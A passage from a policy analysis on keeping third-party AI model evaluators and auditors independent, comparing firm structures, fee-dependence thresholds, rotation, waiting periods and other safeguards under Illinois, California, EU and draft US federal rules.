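Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before anyone investigates, the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the trial was at fault. The firm would admit a fault half the time, and would never accuse itself wrongly. If it clears itself, the chance that it was at fault is still

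0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25%

An outside expert who reaches the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there was a fault, would leave much less doubt:

0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 7%

If the firm does admit a fault, however, the regulator can believe it. The firm should therefore give evidence about what it did in February, but somebody else should judge whether that was good enough.

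US aviation has used this arrangement since 1975, when the National Transportation Safety Board became fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated them because crash investigators sometimes have to criticise the agency that approved the aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer still help the board gather facts, but the board alone decides the probable cause.

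In the EU, the Commission's 12-month look-back would count the February contract against the firm anyway. But a waiting period only addresses the firm's loyalty to the developer. If the incident happened 14 months after the test, the firm might have no recent ties to the developer but would still be reviewing its own work.

The new expert could use much of what the firm collected:

- The digital fingerprint of the February version shows whether the developer later changed the model.
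- The dated trial plan shows whether anyone moved the pass mark after seeing the results.
- A second team can score the volunteers' work and the model's answers again, without knowing the original scores.
- The list of access requests that the developer refused helps to separate the firm's failures from the developer's.

The fingerprint is of little use if the developer has deleted the February version, so the original contract should require the developer to keep a copy.

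The law partly determines whether those records survive. California's ten-year rule would protect them, but an Illinois developer could have forbidden the auditor to keep copies. The Illinois Act exempts working papers from freedom-of-information requests if officials obtain them, so legislators evidently expected some to exist.

The draft Great American AI Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would handle the October problem badly. An IVO would have to tell CAISI promptly if its earlier favourable finding no longer held, but CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that models the IVO had verified "have failed to achieve" acceptable risk mitigation. Read literally, the draft would make an IVO's prompt report grounds for revoking its licence.

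The draft also does not require a different IVO to do the extra audit that CAISI could order after an incident. CAISI could fix this in its conflict-of-interest rules, but it would be safer for Congress to require a different IVO in the bill, and to add that an IVO does not lose its licence solely for promptly reporting an honest mistake.

### Five ways to organise the work

A firm that wants work from both regimes could take several forms. There has been no experiment like the one in Gujarat to compare them, so these ratings are judgments based on the rules and figures above:

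| Structure | Independence | Skill | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit that takes no developer money | Strong, though it needs donors and the developer's cooperation | Strong on models, weaker on company controls | Limited by a small staff | Donors pay |
| Company with separate evaluation and audit arms | Weak if both arms serve the same developer | Strong if the company is large enough | Fast | Low |
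| Accounting firm with a technical subcontractor | Strict professional rules, but possibly many other contracts with the developer | Strong on controls, borrowed for models | Fast to start | High, with two profit margins |
| Consortium that rotates assignments | Strong if an outsider assigns the work | The broadest | Slow at each handover | Moderate to high |
| Separate firms with a shared test facility | Strong | Strong, because each firm can specialise | Slow to set up, then fast | Low once the facility exists |

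Their chances under the three sets of rules also differ. No state has approved any of these structures for frontier audits, and California has yet to write its criteria for IVOs, so the answers are provisional:

| Structure | Illinois audit | California registration or IVO status | EU external evaluator or Commission expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Yes, if it can show competence in auditing | Likely | The strongest candidate for both |
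| Two arms | Probably, since the Act does not mention this conflict | Yes, but probably not for controls that the other arm ran | Possible as an evaluator, weak as an expert |
| Accounting firm and subcontractor | Yes, since the Act accepts contracted experts | Yes, with lighter registry rules for licensed accountants | Depends on both firms' contracts |
| Consortium | Probably, if it is a single legal entity or joint venture | Members may have to register separately | Yes in form, but members' contracts count |
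| Separate firms | Each firm must qualify by itself | Each firm must qualify by itself | Best for firms with no developer clients |

A company with separate evaluation and audit arms is the most natural business structure, but it makes the least convincing auditor. The arms can have different managers, but the same owners profit from both, and an audit that reflected badly on the evaluation arm would cost them money. The separation would not convince the European Commission either, given its rules on shared ownership. This structure is acceptable only if the two arms never serve the same developer, which gives up the saving from already knowing the developer.

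An accounting firm with a technical subcontractor fits Illinois best, because the accountant can hire an evaluator for the technical parts and sign the opinion. Under auditing standards for company accounts, an accountant who relies on an outside expert remains fully responsible for the opinion and must check the expert's competence and objectivity. However, an accountant may not be able to check a virologist's work.

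Subcontractors are also a weak point in the Illinois rules. The Act bans financial interests between the developer and the third party it hires, but does not mention the third party's subcontractors. The report has to disclose conflicts among everyone who worked on the audit, so readers would learn if a subcontractor earned most of its income from the developer, though they might learn this only after the audit was over.

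A non-profit that refuses developers' money avoids that problem. It could even audit for free, since the Act provides that a developer "may" pay its auditor. But at the earlier estimate of $667,000 per audit, five Illinois audits a year would cost donors about $3.3 million. Donors could fairly object to covering a legal obligation of some of the world's richest companies. A levy paid through a public fund would be a better source of funding, if lawmakers created one.

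### Rotation and shared facilities

Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs. A consortium can also keep roles separate. With three members, one could test a developer's models, another could audit the developer, and the third could stay free to help a regulator. If the members shared these roles equally across six developers, each would test two developers' models, audit two other developers and do no work for the remaining two.

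That could work for American cases, but not so well in the EU. A member with no ties to the accused developer would still have contracts with four of its rivals, and the Commission also weighs those. The consortium would need a fourth member that took no developer work. Members also have a reason to go easy on each other, because a firm that criticises another member's February test may have its own work reviewed next. Somebody outside the consortium should therefore assign the reviews.

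Separate firms could instead share a secure laboratory, computing and basic testing software while remaining competitors. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that results are hard to compare when every firm invents its own tests. Open-source testing tools such as HELM and Inspect are a start, but evaluators have no common format for reporting results. A shared facility could impose one. It could also store the fingerprint, the trial plan and the raw results of every test, so the new expert in October would not have to ask the February firm for them.

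Stein and colleagues split an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the nine American and European regimes they studied, public bodies did more of all three where the possible harm was large and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking was expensive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. For AI models, a shared facility could collect evidence for everyone, while different firms judged it before release and after an incident.

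The same paper proposes that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms do most audits of governance and security under public oversight. Its case studies describe who does the work in each industry but don't measure whether the arrangement is effective, so they are suggestive at best. The paper also says a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this, while the EU's enforcement unit has 36.

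Sharing a facility and software also creates risks, because a thief who broke in could reach several developers' models at once, and a flaw in the software could mislead every firm that used it. Each firm should therefore keep some tests of its own. The facility should delete a developer's model as soon as the work is done, and the developer should keep the archived copy.

An accounting firm with a good technical subcontractor is probably the quickest way to get Illinois audits started in 2028. Separate firms that share a facility look better for the longer term, because they get most of the savings of a single firm and a second firm is always available to check the first. Regulators should also support at least one capable evaluator that takes no work from any developer, or they may have no suitable evaluator to call in October.

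### Why six clients are too few

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics sets a numerical warning threshold for a firm's dependence on one client. The threshold applies when the firm audits a listed company or another "public interest entity", and it is based on the fees for all the services that client buys.

If one such client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant, done before it issues the second year's opinion, would reduce the threat enough. If so, it must arrange one. If the client stays above 15% for five years in a row, the firm must resign after the fifth opinion, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that the public interest requires it to stay. The code sets no fixed percentage for other kinds of assurance, so this limit does not bind AI auditors,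 though it is the most obvious one to borrow.

A specialist in frontier AI would find it very hard to stay below 15%. If its only clients were the six accord signatories that Stan lists, and all paid the same, each would provide one-sixth of its income, or 16.7%. So even a firm that won the entire market would be over the limit with every client. It would need a seventh client of the same size, or some other income.

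With n equal clients that each pay a fee F, the other income the firm needs is

(1 / 0.15 − n) × F = (6.67 − n) × F

At $667,000 per audit, a firm with all six clients needs about $440,000 in other income. With three clients it needs $2.4 million, and with one it needs $3.8 million. A large accounting firm already has that income, while a small evaluator would have to find banks, insurers or regulators to provide it.

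Keeping the roles apart makes it harder for a firm to keep each client below 15% of its revenue. Suppose a firm audits three developers and tests models for the other three, at four releases a year and $267,000 per test. Each testing client pays $1.07 million, which is 20.5% of the firm's $5.2 million total. To get below 15%, the firm needs another $1.9 million from other work. If it did both jobs for all six, it would need only $1.2 million. Self-review is still the worse problem, because finding other work reduces a firm's dependence on a client but doesn't make it a fair judge of its own tests.

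A strict 15% ceiling on the share of a firm's revenue from one client would push specialists out and leave the field to large accounting firms, which would be a mistake. It also wouldn't have prevented Andersen's conflict of interest at Enron. Enron's fees in 2000 were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm would have passed, however much the partners on the account depended on those fees. AI auditors should follow the code in using 15% to trigger an outside review, and should also stop tying any partner's pay to keeping one client.

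### Safeguards inside the firm

The rules below combine published proposals, habits from financial audit and inferences from the October example:

| Safeguard | A workable rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| One role per developer | The firm tests a developer's models, audits the developer or helps regulators investigate it | Inference from the October example |
| No advice on controls it later audits | The auditor reports what fails but does not design the repair | Financial audit; Desai raises the same conflict for AI |
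| Rotation | A new firm takes over after three years | Financial audit and the Gujarat trial; the three-year term is a judgment |
| Waiting periods | 12 months for staff who move between a developer and its auditor | Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods in both directions; the length comes from financial audit |
| Publication rights | The developer can correct facts and mark secrets, but cannot block the opinion | Brundage and colleagues want companies to correct facts without influencing conclusions; the ban on blocking is an inference |
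| Outside quality review | Another firm reads the file before the opinion is final | Financial audit; Desai wants independent quality review for AI |
| Fee limit | A client above 15% triggers the outside review | Accountancy code, adapted |
| Disclosure | The firm publishes its clients, funders and commercial ties | Brundage, Desai and Stein all propose some form of this |

The ban on advice needs the most care, because a useful audit has to explain what is wrong. An auditor can report that a filter misses requests in Finnish, but telling the developer to install a particular filter and set its threshold at 0.8 is design work, and the firm would be auditing its own design the next year. Illinois makes this distinction harder to maintain by requiring auditors to recommend improvements. The federal draft makes it harder still, since an IVO would need a procedure for both prescribing corrective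 action and verifying it. Auditors can reduce the conflict by recommending results, such as "the filter should work equally well in every language the product supports", and leaving the method to the developer.

Desai gives the example of an evaluator that issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design, and concludes only that its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". That is too mild for frontier AI, where a different firm should do the audit.

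If a new audit team needs an extra month to learn how a developer works, each change of firm costs about $167,000, or $56,000 a year over a three-year term. The shortage of qualified firms is a bigger obstacle to rotation than the cost. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Partner rotation of this kind may have to suffice for AI audits until there are more qualified firms. The Illinois Act requires neither partner rotation nor firm rotation.

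Waiting periods before an evaluator's staff can join a developer are difficult to impose because developers pay so well. An evaluator in San Francisco usually cannot write one into its employment contracts, since California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a new employer. Financial audit rules avoid this problem by restricting the firm instead of the employee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm may not audit a listed company if a member of its audit team has left to become the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer within the past year.

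Copying that rule directly would let AI developers easily get rid of a tough auditor by hiring one of its staff. A developer that does this should lose the right to choose the replacement. When a developer's employee joins the audit firm instead, the firm need only keep that person off the developer's work for a year.

A firm needs a way to speak publicly if it resigns. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company must announce this within four business days and ask the auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI auditor could put the right to publish such a letter in its contract. Otherwise a developer could refuse access until the auditor resigned, then tell the public that the two had parted amicably.

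For quality review, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that auditors paid by their clients will always be perceived as less impartial, so an accreditor has to oversee them. Until such a body exists, firms could review each other's files, but the field is so small that they would often be reviewing a friend or a competitor.

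Finally, a firm that works in both regimes has to keep each team's information from the other, even if the teams never serve the same developer. Separate computers and locked rooms are easier to arrange than separate staff. A release test with eight specialists and an audit with five people would occupy 13 people, about half of METR's technical staff, and neither team could discuss its work with the other. If the firm has only one expert on a particular pathogen, both teams will want that person's help, and the expert will remember what one team found while helping the other. A small firm in that position should turn down one of the jobs.
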